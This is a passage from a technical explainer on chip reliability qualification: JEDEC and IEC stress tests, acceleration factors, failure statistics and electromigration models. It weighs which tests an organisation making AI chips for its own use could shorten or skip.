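# Chip reliability qualification and how much of it an AI actor supplying itself could skip

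## What chip qualification is and who sets its demands

Chip qualification is a set of stress tests that a sample of chips, or of test structures made in the same process, must pass before a manufacturer begins normal production. Engineers run the samples hot, raise their voltage, hold them in damp air, and repeatedly heat and cool them, so that faults that would take years to appear in a customer's machine appear within weeks. Most of the industry takes its tests from JEDEC, a standards body whose members include chip makers and the companies that buy from them.

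The longest of the common tests last 1,000 hours, a little under six weeks, and a new manufacturing process needs a lot of testing before its first product reaches them. An organisation that makes AI chips only for its own use (a self-supplying actor) has no outside customer waiting for a test report. Which tests could it drop to get its chips months sooner?

Henderson (2018), in *Qualification Process Part 1*, starts from a buyer who wants to know that a seller's circuits will work in the buyer's product. Data that satisfy the seller may not convince the buyer, so the two need a framework on which both agree. SiliconBlue Technologies' *iCE65 Family Ultra Low-Power FPGA Device Qualification Report* (2011), written for buyers of small programmable chips, concedes that the company's testing can be costly and slow, but adds that "it serves to minimize the customer's component qualification burden".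 An AI actor supplying itself can do without the proof for outsiders, but it still needs to know whether the chips will last. Because the same tests serve both purposes, it is hard to say how much testing the actor could skip.

### From wafer to packaged chip

A fab, or chip factory, builds chips on wafers, discs of silicon that are usually 30 cm across and move through the plant in batches called lots. Machines first form the transistors, each with a very thin insulating layer under its control electrode, the gate. Engineers call this stage the front end. In the next stage, the back end, machines add layers of metal wiring on top of the transistors, with more insulator between the layers. Many companies that design chips own no fab and pay a foundry, a firm that manufactures other companies' designs, to make their chips.

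Shauly's *Introduction to Environmental Reliability (Product Qualification)* (2025), a course from the Israeli foundry Tower Semiconductor, describes the steps after the wafer leaves the line. Testers probe each chip while it is still part of the wafer. The good chips go into packages, which protect the silicon and connect it to a circuit board, and then go through a final electrical test with tight limits. Samples for the stress tests come from the chips that pass. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (JESD47, 2018) requires samples to come from the same site and process as the product and to have gone through every production step, including any screening. Qualification results therefore describe chips that have already been screened, and a maker that later drops the screening can no longer rely on them.

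Large AI processors complicate the last steps because they usually share a package with stacks of memory from another supplier. Alan Liao of FormFactor, which makes equipment for probing chips, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips To Last Their Expected Lifetimes* that testers check the memory, the processor and the silicon layer that joins them separately, then test everything again after assembly. He also said that if the finished package fails, it is unclear which company is responsible. No company can remove that problem through an internal decision.

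### Failures over a chip's life

The failure rate of a large group of chips follows a bathtub-shaped curve as the chips age. It starts high, drops and stays flat for a long time, then climbs again at the end.

The failure rate starts high because of manufacturing defects. A stray metal particle in the wiring or a weak spot in a gate insulator can go undetected in the final test and cause an early failure, in the first weeks or months of use. Once the weak chips have failed, the rate falls to its lowest level, where failures are random. Shauly's main example is particle radiation that upsets memory cells. He classes damage from static discharge or voltage surges separately because it comes from exceeding a chip's rated limits.

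The climb at the end is wear-out, which affects the whole population of chips. Current slowly moves metal atoms along the wires until a wire breaks or touches its neighbour (electromigration). Voltage across a thin insulator eventually breaks through it (dielectric breakdown). Transistors also drift from their original properties and switch more slowly (transistor ageing). A well-designed process delays all of this until the chip is no longer in use.

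Engineers count failures in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. SiliconBlue set itself a limit of 50 FIT in the long operating-life test. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would mean at most about one failure every 200 hours. NASA (2023) cautioned in a workshop talk on life testing that the usual calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so the result doesn't show when the rate will start to rise.

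Suppose an actor in a hurry plans to replace its chips after four years, a reasonable assumption for AI hardware. That is about 35,000 hours of continuous running, so wear-out that begins at 60,000 hours would not affect it. Early failures would hurt it as much as anyone else, and would probably come at the worst time, while the new cluster is starting up. The case for dropping tests therefore seems stronger for wear-out than for defects, provided that wear-out does begin late. On an immature process, the purpose of the wear-out tests is to find out whether it does.

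### Process, product and single chip

People in the industry use "qualification" loosely, and discussions of skipping it often conflate three activities that differ in who does them and how long they take. A foundry qualifies a manufacturing process, a chip maker qualifies a product made in that process, and the chip maker or its contractor may separately screen every chip it ships.

The reference for qualifying a manufacturing process is JEDEC's *Foundry Process Qualification Guidelines* (JEP001, 2014), which describes two levels of testing. JEDEC has since divided it into parts for wiring, transistors and working test chips.

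Level 1 looks for weaknesses in the process itself, mostly wear-out. Engineers make special structures such as test wires, chains of vertical connections and single transistors, and stress them at temperatures and voltages far above normal use. Henderson (2018), in *Qualification Process Part 2*, describes the version that engineers run on the wafer as a stress to failure: the structures run until they break, and a model then converts the time to failure into an expected life under normal conditions. TSMC's results for its 65-nanometre process, which SiliconBlue reprinted for its own customers, give an idea of the demands:

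- For the gate insulator, the predicted time until 0.1% of samples broke down had to exceed 10 years at 125°C with the voltage 10% above nominal.
- For the wiring, engineers pushed currents of 1 to 5 million amperes per square centimetre through most of the test lines at 300°C. The predicted time until 0.1% had failed, with a 10% rise in resistance counting as failure, had to exceed 100,000 hours at 110°C.
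- For one common form of transistor ageing the requirement was only 5 years, and a 10% loss of current counted as failure.

Level 2 tests a working circuit, which JEDEC calls a technology qualification vehicle, rather than isolated structures. The foundry stresses it much as it would a finished product, including a long run at high temperature. The vehicle is commonly a large block of SRAM, the fast memory found on processors. Shauly recommends sizes from 2 megabits for a 180-nanometre process to 512 megabits at 16 nanometres. SRAM is good for finding defects because it is dense and easy to test, but its layout is very uniform, and Shauly warns that it cannot reveal problems that arise where the layout varies. Much of an AI processor is arithmetic logic with a layout quite unlike a memory array, so some faults can pass through both levels and first appear when the product itself is stress-tested.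 JEDEC's *Foundry Process Qualification Guidelines* (2024), the newest part of the guidelines, specifically covers these vehicles.

JEP001 contains no pass or fail values. Foundries set those values, taking into account the application, the typical chip size and the layout, and customers accept or dispute them.

JESD47 covers product qualification, and its rules are already more lenient than their reputation suggests. By default, JEDEC requires samples from at least three nonconsecutive lots. A new or redesigned chip may need only one lot if it belongs to an already qualified family, meaning one with the same process and design rules and similar circuits. For a unique and expensive component, a maker may use a third of the listed sample size. Makers don't have to repeat the wear-out studies for each new device. SiliconBlue used these allowances freely. It stress-tested two of its chips in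 one package, and declared a smaller third chip and several other packages qualified by extension.

All of this helps a self-supplying actor that orders chips from an established foundry. Level 1 is already complete before the actor submits a design, and needing one lot instead of three shortens the wait for wafers. An actor that builds its own fab benefits much less, because JEDEC requires requalification for a manufacturing line not yet qualified for the process and treats any reduction in minimum feature size of more than 20% as a new process.

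Screening removes bad chips, while qualification judges a design. The classic form of screening is burn-in, a short run under heat and raised voltage that makes defective chips fail before they leave the factory. Shauly's example is one to two hours at 150°C. Skipping burn-in saves equipment and handling but hardly any calendar time, and the early failures then happen in the cluster. JEDEC lists eliminating burn-in among the changes for which it recommends new stress testing. Some buyers with their own standards do extensive screening themselves. NASA describes an approach at its Goddard centre in which engineers screen every plastic-packaged part, run qualification tests on the same lot that will fly, and ask the manufacturer for little data.

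### The main tests

The current edition of JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* is JESD47M, published in August 2025. The table gives the requirements of the 2018 edition for chips in ordinary plastic packages. JEDEC has revised the document twice since then, so some values may have changed, but the central one has stayed the same. Shauly's 2025 course and Qualcomm's *Part reliability* pages both give 1,000 hours at 125°C on three lots of 77 chips for the operating-life test. The table's last row belongs to process qualification.

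| Test | Typical conditions and length | Sample | Failure it aims to provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature operating life (HTOL) | Running at 125°C and at least maximum rated voltage, 1,000 hours | 3 lots of 77 | Random failures and slow degradation in a working circuit |
| Early life failure rate | As HTOL, 48 to 168 hours | 1,833 chips without a failure, to show at most 500 failures per million at 60% confidence | Manufacturing defects |
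| Low-temperature operating life | Running at about 50°C, 1,000 hours | 1 lot of 32 | Transistor ageing by hot carriers |
| High-temperature storage | 150°C without power, 1,000 hours | 3 lots of 25 | Diffusion, oxidation and unwanted metal compounds in the package |
| Humidity with voltage | 85°C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours, or a harsher version for 96 to 264 hours | 3 lots of 25 | Corrosion and ion migration |
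| Temperature cycling | For example 700 cycles from −55°C to 125°C, or 2,300 from 0°C to 100°C | 3 lots of 25 | Cracks and fatigue where materials expand at different rates |
| Electrostatic discharge | Brief pulses from two standard sources | 3 chips for each source | Damage from static electricity in handling |
| Latch-up | Excess voltage and current at the pins | 1 lot of 3 | An internal short circuit that stays on once triggered |
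| Wear-out tests (level 1) | Far above normal stress, usually until failure | Test structures, typically from 3 lots | Electromigration, dielectric breakdown, transistor ageing |

The high-temperature operating life (HTOL) test allows no failures. If all 231 chips pass, there is 90% confidence that no more than 1% would fail under the test conditions. Depending on the failure mechanism, 1,000 hours at 125°C can represent nine years of use or little more than one. JEDEC notes that projecting a failure rate usually takes larger samples than qualification requires.

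The three-lot plan consumes about 500 chips, not counting the early-life test, whose survivors can go on to other tests. For a large AI processor, that is a significant expense but small compared with the cost of a cluster, and the allowance for unique and expensive parts would cut the number to under 200. Time is the main constraint, and only a few tests in the table take long. Static discharge and latch-up tests are quick and need only a handful of chips, so dropping them would gain little. The humidity test already has a fast version. Low-temperature operating life takes 1,000 hours, but JEDEC accepts suitable wafer-level data in its place. That leaves high-temperature operating life (HTOL) and hot storage. Because different chips can go through these tests at the same time, cutting HTOL alone saves very little if hot storage still has to run for 1,000 hours.

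Temperature cycling is one standard test that can far exceed what a data centre needs. JEDEC's profile for a server is 11 years of life with 44 swings of 40°C, roughly what one would expect of a machine that is almost never switched off. By JEDEC's formula for solder fatigue, 700 cycles from −55°C to 125°C equal 14,175 such swings, more than 300 times the requirement. By this calculation, a much shorter test would be enough for a server chip. But the 44 swings are an assumption about use. If an AI chip heats and cools by 40°C ten times a day as jobs start and stop, it goes through 14,600 swings in four years, more than the full test covers. An actor that wants to cut this test would first have to measure the temperature swings its own workloads cause.

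### Where lifetime targets come from

The 10 years expected of an insulator and the 100,000 hours expected of a wire are set by commercial expectations rather than physics, and they vary. *Introduction to Qualification Plan* (Shauly, 2025) gives 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years, as the typical criterion for consumer products, and adds that chip designers often accept seven years or even five. Other markets, including cars, demand 10 to 20 years. JEDEC's table of use conditions for solder joints lists four years for mobile devices, five for desktop computers, 10 for networking equipment, 11 for servers and 15 for telecoms.

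Part of the variation reflects how hard a failed chip is to replace, a factor that Semiconductor Engineering lists alongside safety and the end market. Chips in AI clusters are relatively easy to replace because technicians can reach every machine and the operator can keep spares. Lifetimes are better compared in powered hours than in years, since some devices run far more than others. Tanj Bennett, commenting under the Semiconductor Engineering article, points out that a car may be powered for only 5,000 hours in ten years, while a phone may reach that total in ten months. A training chip that runs continuously reaches 5,000 hours in seven months and 43,800 hours in five years. A four- or five-year target for an AI chip therefore cuts the usual 100,000 hours by more than half, a much smaller reduction than the same number of years would mean for a car.

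A chip's mission profile is the full description of what it will go through, including temperatures, voltages, workload and years of use. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes guidelines for building a qualification plan around one (IEC, 2023). JEDEC's *Application Specific Qualification Using Knowledge Based Test Methodology* (2015) describes a companion method, in which the length and conditions of a test vary with the application as long as engineers know the failure mechanism. The method doesn't cover quick pass-or-fail checks such as static discharge. A self-supplying actor could therefore write a profile for four years in a cooled hall, derive shorter tests from it and still follow published industry practice.

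A self-supplying AI actor could also go further than the methods allow, because nothing in JEDEC's documents requires anyone to use them. A maker that leaves out a JESD47 requirement just can't claim conformity. Where the standard leaves room, as with sampling plans or cycling conditions, JEDEC mostly leaves the matter to agreement between supplier and customer, which in a self-supplying organisation are two departments. This freedom covers only what the organisation makes itself. If it buys its memory stacks or hires another company for packaging, those suppliers have their own test plans and their own views on who pays when a package fails.

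## How a thousand-hour test stands in for years of use

An organisation that writes its own mission profile still has to convert it into hours in an oven. This is possible because most of the processes that wear out a chip run faster when the chip is hot. In the HTOL test, engineers mount finished chips on boards inside an oven, power them up, and feed in signals that keep the circuits switching for 1,000 hours.

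*Steady-State Life* (1993), a US military test method, also lets engineers stop to measure the chips after 168 and 504 hours. They then have 96 hours to finish measuring. If they take longer, the chips must go back under stress for at least another day. This rule is sensible because some transistor ageing reverses once the stress ends.

### Converting oven hours into years

The acceleration factor is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of stress represents. For temperature, engineers calculate it with the Arrhenius equation, which chemists use to describe how reactions speed up with heat:

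AF = exp[(Ea / k) × (1/Tuse − 1/Tstress)]

AF is the acceleration factor. Tuse and Tstress are the temperatures of the silicon itself (the junction temperature) in service and in the test, expressed in kelvin (Celsius plus 273). k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000863 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy in eV, which measures how strongly a particular failure mechanism responds to heat. It is usually assumed to be 0.7 eV.

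A chip that runs at 55°C (328 K) might be tested at 125°C (398 K). The difference between 1/328 and 1/398 is 0.000536, and 0.7 divided by k is about 8,111. Their product is 4.35, and the exponential of 4.35 is about 77. One thousand hours in the oven therefore stand for 77,000 hours of use, a little under nine years. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* gives the same factor of 77, while JEDEC gets 78.6 and rounds the result to nine years.

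If the chip runs at 85°C instead of 55°C, the acceleration factor drops to slightly under 10, and the same six weeks of testing cover only 1.1 years of use, almost eight years less.

An actor that cares about only one year of use, or 8,760 hours, needs 114 hours of testing if its chips run at 55°C, which saves 37 days. If they run at 85°C, it needs about 900 hours and saves four days. The table also covers two more temperatures and a four-year target. All the figures assume that only heat speeds up the test.

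| Chip temperature in use | Factor at 0.7 eV | Use that 1,000 test hours represent | Test hours for one year of use | Test hours for four years of use | Test hours for one year of use at 0.4 eV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50°C | 114 | 13 years | 77 | 310 | 590 |
| 55°C | 77 | 8.8 years | 114 | 455 | 730 |
| 72°C | 23 | 2.6 years | 380 | 1,530 | 1,470 |
| 85°C | 9.8 | 1.1 years | 900 | 3,590 | 2,390 |

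The last column shows the risk of cutting the test to 114 hours. JEDEC gives the example of a mechanism with an activation energy of 0.4 eV, for which the acceleration factor at 55°C is only about 12, so 1,000 hours of testing represent only 1.4 years of use. Such mechanisms are not unusual. Vigrass's *Calculation of Semiconductor Failure Rates*, an explainer from the chip maker Intersil, lists 0.3 to 0.5 eV for defects in the gate insulator, 0.6 eV for electromigration in aluminium wires, 0.9 eV for electromigration at the contacts between layers, and 1.3 eV for charge injection into the insulator. These values come from older processes, and AI chips have copper wiring, but they show how much activation energy varies between mechanisms. Engineers find a mechanism's activation energy by making the failure happen at two or more temperatures and comparing the times to failure. For some mechanisms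 they also use fuller models, such as Black's equation for electromigration, which adds the effect of current.

An example from Vigrass shows how much the estimated failure rate depends on the activation energy assumed for each failure. Engineers stress 600 chips for 3,000 hours in an oven at 150°C, and the chips heat themselves by another 20°C. One chip fails because of a flaw in the wafer's patterning (0.7 eV) and another because of a defect in the insulator (0.3 eV). The acceleration factor is 148 for the patterning flaw and 8.5 for the insulator defect. The estimated failure rate at 55°C is 218 FIT with 95% confidence, and the insulator defect accounts for about 95% of it. Using 0.7 eV for both failures would have given 24 FIT.

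Defects in the insulator are a typical cause of early failure, and heat hardly speeds up these failures. A test that relies on heat to save time is therefore weakest at catching them. This weakness matters more to an actor with a short horizon than to a seller of ten-year chips, because early failures are the ones the actor most needs to find.

### How hot AI chips run

Vigrass notes that chip companies generally publish failure rates at 55°C, though in his worked example that is the temperature around the chip, and the silicon runs 20°C hotter. The temperature of the silicon in an AI accelerator depends largely on cooling. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared two servers with eight NVIDIA H100 processors each, one liquid-cooled and one air-cooled. Under load, the liquid-cooled processors stayed between 41 and 50°C, and the air-cooled ones ranged from 54 to 72°C.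 The comparison covers only two machines in one well-chilled room, but *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) cites almost the same range, 50 to 72°C, for air-cooled accelerators in production. It also gives about 85°C as the temperature at which an older NVIDIA processor, the V100, begins to slow itself down. So 55°C is a fair figure for a well-cooled chip, while 85°C is closer to a limit than to a typical running temperature. For an air-cooled chip at 72°C, the top of the measured range, a standard test would stand in for 2.6 years of use.

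Liquid cooling won't necessarily keep chips this cool in future. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* reports that NVIDIA's Rubin servers accept coolant at up to 45°C, which saves energy. The water loop in Latif and colleagues' data centre was at 20°C, and their liquid-cooled processors ran 21 to 30°C above it. With the same gap, 45°C coolant would put the processors at 66 to 75°C. This estimate is crude, since newer chips draw more power and the plumbing differs, but temperatures that high would remove most of liquid cooling's advantage over air. The reported temperatures may also be lower than those at the hottest spots on a large die, where wear-out will begin.

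AI chips are also rarely idle. *GreenDynaMix* (2026) measured close to 100% utilisation on server, desktop and embedded processors running a small language model, because text generation leaves almost no idle time between steps. When the load varies, the paper uses the standard method of weighting the acceleration factor at each temperature by the share of time the chip spends there. A chip that spends 80% of a year at 55°C and 20% at 85°C ages as much as it would in about 270 hours at 125°C, and two-thirds of that ageing happens in the hot fifth of the year. An actor would therefore gain more from preventing temperature peaks than from lowering the average temperature by a degree or two.

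### Adding voltage

According to JEDEC, engineers can combine heat with extra voltage to reach the same equivalent life in a shorter test, because extra voltage accelerates many failure mechanisms, including dielectric breakdown. *Semiconductor devices* (2023), IEC's mission-profile guide (IEC 63287-2), gives the example of a car chip that normally runs at 3.3 volts. With heat alone, the test would need 3,910 hours at 125°C to represent the chip's life. Raising the voltage by 20%, to 3.96 volts, multiplies the acceleration by 14 and cuts the test to 279 hours.

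For the 85°C chip, an extra acceleration factor of eight would make 1,000 hours represent nearly nine years again, and a factor of 14 would cut the one-year test from 900 hours to about 64. But the factor of 14 comes from IEC's example. An AI processor's logic runs below one volt and has a far thinner insulator, so the actor would need a voltage constant for its own process, which it would normally get from the foundry. A voltage factor measured for breakdown also doesn't apply to failure mechanisms that respond to something other than voltage.

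Engineers can also make the opposite mistake and assume too high a voltage in use. Many chips start life at a lower voltage and raise it as their transistors slow down. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) simulates this voltage history over ten years and finds that the usual practice of assuming the maximum voltage throughout substantially overestimates ageing. If that holds on real silicon, a chip retired after two or three years would spend most of its life at the lower voltages, and a test length based on the maximum would be too long.

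### What 231 survivors prove

The number of chips tested determines how much we can conclude from the result about untested chips.

If all 231 chips in the standard test plan pass, that gives 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the chips made would fail the test. If 1% would fail, the chance that 231 picked at random all pass is 0.99 to the power of 231, or just under 10%. A clean result doesn't show that no chips would fail, and 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster is a thousand chips.

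To get a failure rate from the same result, engineers usually assume that the rate is constant. They multiply the number of chips by the test hours and the acceleration factor to get equivalent device-hours, then divide a statistical constant by that total. At 90% confidence, the constant is 2.30 if no chips fail and 3.89 if one does. Analog Devices gives the general formula, which takes the constant from the chi-squared distribution and so works for tests with or without failures.

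Testing 231 chips for 1,000 hours at an acceleration factor of 77 gives 17.8 million equivalent hours at 55°C. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 129 FIT, or about 0.11% of chips a year. Cutting the test to 114 hours leaves 2.0 million equivalent hours and raises the bound to about 1,140 FIT, or 1% a year. In the 100,000-chip cluster, 129 FIT would mean about one failure every three days, and 1,140 FIT would mean nearly three a day.

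These are upper bounds, and the true failure rate may be far lower. Analog Devices warns that the calculation gives artificially high rates when the sample is small. With the shorter test, the owner can't rule out a failure rate of 1% a year, though the chips themselves are no worse. An owner with spare chips may accept that uncertainty.

The bound also moves with choices that have nothing to do with the chips:

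- At 60% confidence, the level that companies commonly publish, the full test gives 52 FIT instead of 129.
- JEDEC's allowance for unique and expensive parts cuts the sample to 77 chips and triples the bound, to 388 FIT. With 77 chips and 114 hours it is about 3,400 FIT, or 3% a year.
- Vigrass's company assumes 1.0 eV when no chip fails in the life test. That raises the acceleration factor to about 500 and lowers the bound for the full test to 20 FIT.

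A test without failures can't show which mechanism would have failed first, so it can't support one activation energy over another. *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test* (Chen, 2023), a NASA workshop talk that cautioned against assuming a constant failure rate, used a pessimistic 0.3 eV. With that value, a military-style test of 45 chips for 1,000 hours with no failures shows, at 90% confidence, only that at least half the chips would last ten years at 55°C.

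### More chips or more hours

An actor that makes its own chips may have plenty of them and very little time. Whether it can trade one for the other depends on how the failure rate changes with age. Engineers describe this with the Weibull distribution, in which the share of chips that have failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

Here η (eta) is the time by which about 63% of parts have failed, and β (beta), the shape parameter, determines how the failure rate changes with age. The rate is constant when β is 1. It falls with age when β is below 1, as in early life, and rises when β is above 1, as in wear-out.

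The chance that all N chips survive a test of length t is exp[−N(t/η)^β]. If that chance is held at 10%, the test time is proportional to N^(−1/β). With a constant failure rate (β = 1), eight times as many chips allow a test one-eighth as long, so the 114-hour test would match the full one if the actor tested about 2,030 chips. For wear-out with β equal to 3, eight times as many chips only halve the time, so a short test reveals little about wear-out however many chips it includes. Adding chips shortens the test most for early failures. If β is 0.5, doubling the sample cuts the time to a quarter, which fits JEDEC's early-life test, with its large sample and its maximum of 168 hours.

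A self-supplying actor can collect device-hours from its own cluster, a source that a seller of chips lacks. A cluster of 100,000 chips running at 55°C accumulates 17.8 million device-hours in 178 hours, a little over a week. The standard HTOL test is meant to represent the same number, but the cluster's hours come from real workloads at real temperatures, so they don't depend on an estimated acceleration factor. The cluster can therefore replace the test for random failures after about a week, but not for wear-out, because each chip has run for only that long.

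Even if the actor installs its chips before the test finishes, the test samples can stay ahead of them in aging. After 168 hours, the samples have aged the equivalent of about 18 months at 55°C, or about ten weeks at 85°C. If the actor installs its chips then and leaves the samples in the oven, the samples age 77 hours for every hour the cluster runs at 55°C, or nearly ten for every hour at 85°C. A wear-out problem would show up in the oven first, provided the acceleration factor is roughly right and the installed chips come from the same process as the samples. The actor could no longer prevent the problem, but it would have some warning.

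IEC's example for the car chip combines ageing and sample size. The car runs for 500 hours a year over 15 years, with the silicon at 20 to 145°C. At the raised voltage and 125°C, 279 hours of testing age the chip as much as those 15 years of use. IEC then calculates how long the test must run to show with 90% confidence that no more than 0.1% of chips would wear out in that time. Assuming a β of 3, a test of 45 chips must run for 1,037 hours and a test of 231 chips for 601 hours, so testing about five times as many chips shortens the test by about 40%.

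The same method works for an AI chip running at 55°C, assuming 0.7 eV, a β of 3 and no extra voltage. With 231 chips and a limit of 1% worn out at the end of life, the test has to represent almost exactly one lifetime, which takes 114 hours for a one-year life and 455 hours for a four-year life. IEC's stricter limit of 0.1% raises these times to 245 and 980 hours. The conventional 1,000 hours is therefore about right for a four-year life in a well-cooled hall, and an actor can justify a much shorter test only if it accepts a shorter life or a higher share of worn-out chips. At 72°C, the four-year test to 0.1% would take about 3,300 hours, so the standard test would be much too short.

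### What the standards already allow

JEDEC's note on the HTOL test describes 1,000 hours as generally acceptable, but cautions that this "does not necessarily imply the demonstration of the lifetime requirement" for a particular use. JEDEC says a maker also needs wafer-level data on each wear-out mechanism to be sure of the lifetime. Those data supply the activation energies and β values that the calculations above had to assume. An actor with a new process of its own has no firm basis for choosing any HTOL length until it has produced them.

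JEDEC used to recommend tailoring more strongly. The 2009 edition of its qualification standard called tests fitted to known use conditions "the preferred approach to this default standard". The 2018 edition dropped that sentence and mentions the tailoring method, JESD94, as a way to develop additional tests. JEDEC reaffirmed JESD94 in 2021, and a standards catalogue lists the 2015 text as current.

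IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2025), the international HTOL method numbered IEC 60749-23, bases the test's duration on how much the stress accelerates aging, so that the test meets or exceeds the equivalent lifetime in the field. The previous edition described 1,000 hours at 125°C as typical, whereas in the new one 1,000 hours is described as a "common legacy stress duration" for a benchmark test. Engineers may also run different blocks of a chip at different temperatures, as long as each reaches its equivalent lifetime, which helps with large processors that heat unevenly.

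Tailoring can also lengthen a test. In IEC's three car examples, a test of 231 chips must run 281 hours for a part in the cabin, 601 hours for one near the engine, and 1,137 hours for an engine part in a car that runs 800 hours a year. The automotive industry's standard, AEC-Q100, specifies 1,000 hours for all of them. ZVEI's *Robustness Validation Semiconductor* (2015), a handbook from the German electrical industry association, explains how suppliers to carmakers choose between the standard duration, a longer one, and robustness validation. In robustness validation, engineers measure how much margin a chip has beyond what its mission profile requires.

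IEC expects the vendor and the user to agree on the mission profile. When both belong to one organisation, no outsider can object if the profile assumes too low an operating temperature.

### The limits of harsher stress

Running the test hotter makes it shorter. For the ordinary military grade, *Steady-State Life* allows 1,000 hours at 125°C, about six weeks, to be replaced with 184 hours at 150°C or, with special approval, 40 hours at 175°C. A 40-hour HTOL would hardly be worth skipping, since it takes less than two days.

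The times in the table are equivalent only if the activation energy is about 1 eV. At 0.7 eV, 40 hours at 175°C are equivalent to about 390 hours at 125°C, and at 0.4 eV to about 150. For class S, the stricter class meant for space, the same method requires 500 hours at 150°C instead of 184 and has no 175°C option. The further the test conditions are from normal use, the more the result depends on the assumed activation energy, which the test itself can't measure.

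Harsher stress can also break chips in ways that normal use never would. For this reason, JEDEC warns against running its tests indiscriminately and advises against any test condition whose severity is known or suspected to cause the failures. Its note on the high-temperature storage test gives the example of Kirkendall voiding, in which metals in a joint diffuse into each other at unequal speeds at very high temperatures and leave holes. This may never happen at operating temperature. The note also warns that heat above 180°C can suppress stress migration, the slow movement of metal in the wiring under mechanical tension, so chips could pass a test they might have failed in a cooler oven.

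A hot transistor in a powered chip leaks more current, the current heats it further, and this thermal runaway can destroy the chip within moments. A large AI processor that draws hundreds of watts is an obvious candidate. For high-power parts, *Steady-State Life* lets engineers lower the oven temperature to keep the silicon within 175 to 200°C. According to the same method, circuits generally stop operating normally at 175°C and above, and engineers have to choose the voltages carefully to stress the important parts without damaging others. A chip with built-in thermal protection may also shut itself down during the test, after which it no longer ages as it would in use. IEC forbids test conditions that could trigger the shutdown.

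Voltage is limited in a similar way. IEC lets engineers exceed the maximum operating voltage to speed up the test, but not the absolute maximum rating, beyond which damage is likely. There may be little room between the two. JEDEC says the maximum operating voltage is usually 5 to 10% above nominal, and the foundry specifies how much higher a process can go.

A false failure can delay an actor in a hurry by more time than the harsher test saved. When a chip fails at 175°C, engineers have to cut it open, find the cause and decide whether it could happen at 60°C. If they can't tell, they have to run the slower test anyway, starting several weeks later than if they had chosen it first.

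## Laboratory tests of a chip's wiring and insulators

The level 1 wear-out tests provide the activation energies and Weibull shape parameters that the HTOL calculations had to assume. Designers also use the results to limit the current in each wire and the supply voltage. An actor that skips these tests has to design its chip without knowing those limits, whereas skipping HTOL loses evidence about a finished chip.

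### How current wears out a wire

Electrons moving through a wire collide with its metal atoms and push some of them along. *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems* (Sapatnekar, 2026) describes how this "electron wind" carries atoms from the end where the electrons enter to the far end. Copper wires sit in a thin lining, usually of tantalum, which copper atoms can't cross, so no new copper arrives to replace them. Tension builds at the depleted end until a void opens. At the other end, the extra metal can crack the insulation and touch a neighbouring wire. Current can flow through the lining around a small void, so the wire's resistance rises before the connection fails. Engineers therefore usually count a 10% rise as a failure.

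The atoms travel mainly along the boundaries between metal grains and along the top surface, under the layer that caps the wire, so the wire's lifetime depends heavily on how well the cap sticks. *Introduction to Electromigration* (Shauly, 2025) reproduces results from the foundry GlobalFoundries in which a thin cobalt-alloy cap extended copper's lifetime about a hundredfold. Wires of the same size from two fabs can have very different lifetimes, so one fab's published figures are a poor guide to another's.

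The standard model is Black's equation:

t50 = (A / j^n) × exp(Ea / kT)

- t50 is the time by which half of the wires have failed.
- A is a constant for the wire's material and structure.
- j is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-section.
- n describes how strongly the lifetime depends on current. It is usually between 1 and 2. Shauly gives about 1.2 for copper, where growing the void takes most of the time, and about 2 for aluminium, where starting one does.
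- Ea, k and T are the activation energy, Boltzmann's constant and the temperature, as in the Arrhenius equation. Shauly's typical activation energy for copper is 0.85 eV.

Short wires can escape the damage entirely. The atoms that pile up at the far end push back against the wind, and in a short wire this back-pressure can cancel the wind before a void opens. Once the forces balance, the stress changes evenly along the wire, from tension at one end to compression at the other, and the peak tension is proportional to the current density times the length. The wire survives indefinitely if that product stays below a critical value:

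j × L < (jL)crit = 2Ωσc / (eZ*ρ)

Here L is the length, Ω the volume of one atom, σc the tension at which a void opens, e the electron's charge, Z* a measure of how hard the electron wind pushes, and ρ the resistivity. Engineers call this the Blech effect, after its discoverer, Ilan Blech. Shauly gives a critical value of 2,500 to 4,500 amperes per centimetre for copper, so at 2 million amperes per square centimetre, any wire shorter than about 12 to 22 micrometres is safe. Designers therefore break long connections into short pieces on different layers.

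### From broken wires to a limit on current

The Blech effect also means that a test wire has to be long, or it might never fail. Shauly's plan for consumer chips uses wires longer than 400 micrometres, some at the minimum allowed width and others about 3 micrometres wide, with 15 to 20 wires for each stress condition. It needs at least four groups of wires, covering three currents and two temperatures. Comparing results across currents gives n, just as comparing them across temperatures gives Ea.

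The test structure also affects the results. In *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models*, a review for the chip makers' consortium SEMATECH, Blish and Durrant (2000) warned that a common structure with plain connecting pads gave overly optimistic results compared with wires fed through vias, the vertical connections between layers. A large pad can act as a reservoir, supplying atoms to the end of the wire that is losing them. The void also forms in a different place depending on whether electrons enter from above or below, so engineers test both directions.

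Shauly reproduces a set of lifetimes that Li, Chen and Zhang published in 2022:

| Test temperature | Median time to failure |
|---|---|
| 350°C | 19 hours |
| 325°C | 33 hours |
| 300°C | 67 hours |
| 275°C | 123 hours |
| 250°C | 270 hours |

Half the wires in the coolest group failed within 11 days. Nearly all of them would fail within about three weeks, assuming failure times vary moderately between wires. The groups can run at the same time in different ovens, so the whole stress test would take roughly three weeks if the first attempt succeeds and the lab has enough equipment.

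The three hottest groups reach their medians within three days, but they give an activation energy of 0.786 eV, while the three coolest give 0.720 eV. Shauly attributes the change to mechanical stress in the wire, which also varies with temperature. Extrapolating to 110°C gives a median life of about 178,000 hours from the hot groups and about 93,000 from the cool ones. Stopping after the hot groups would save more than two weeks but nearly double the predicted life, and overestimating life is more dangerous than underestimating it.

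A designer needs a limit on current rather than a median life. The times to failure of test wires usually follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The time by which 0.1% have failed is

t0.1% = t50 × exp(−3.09σ)

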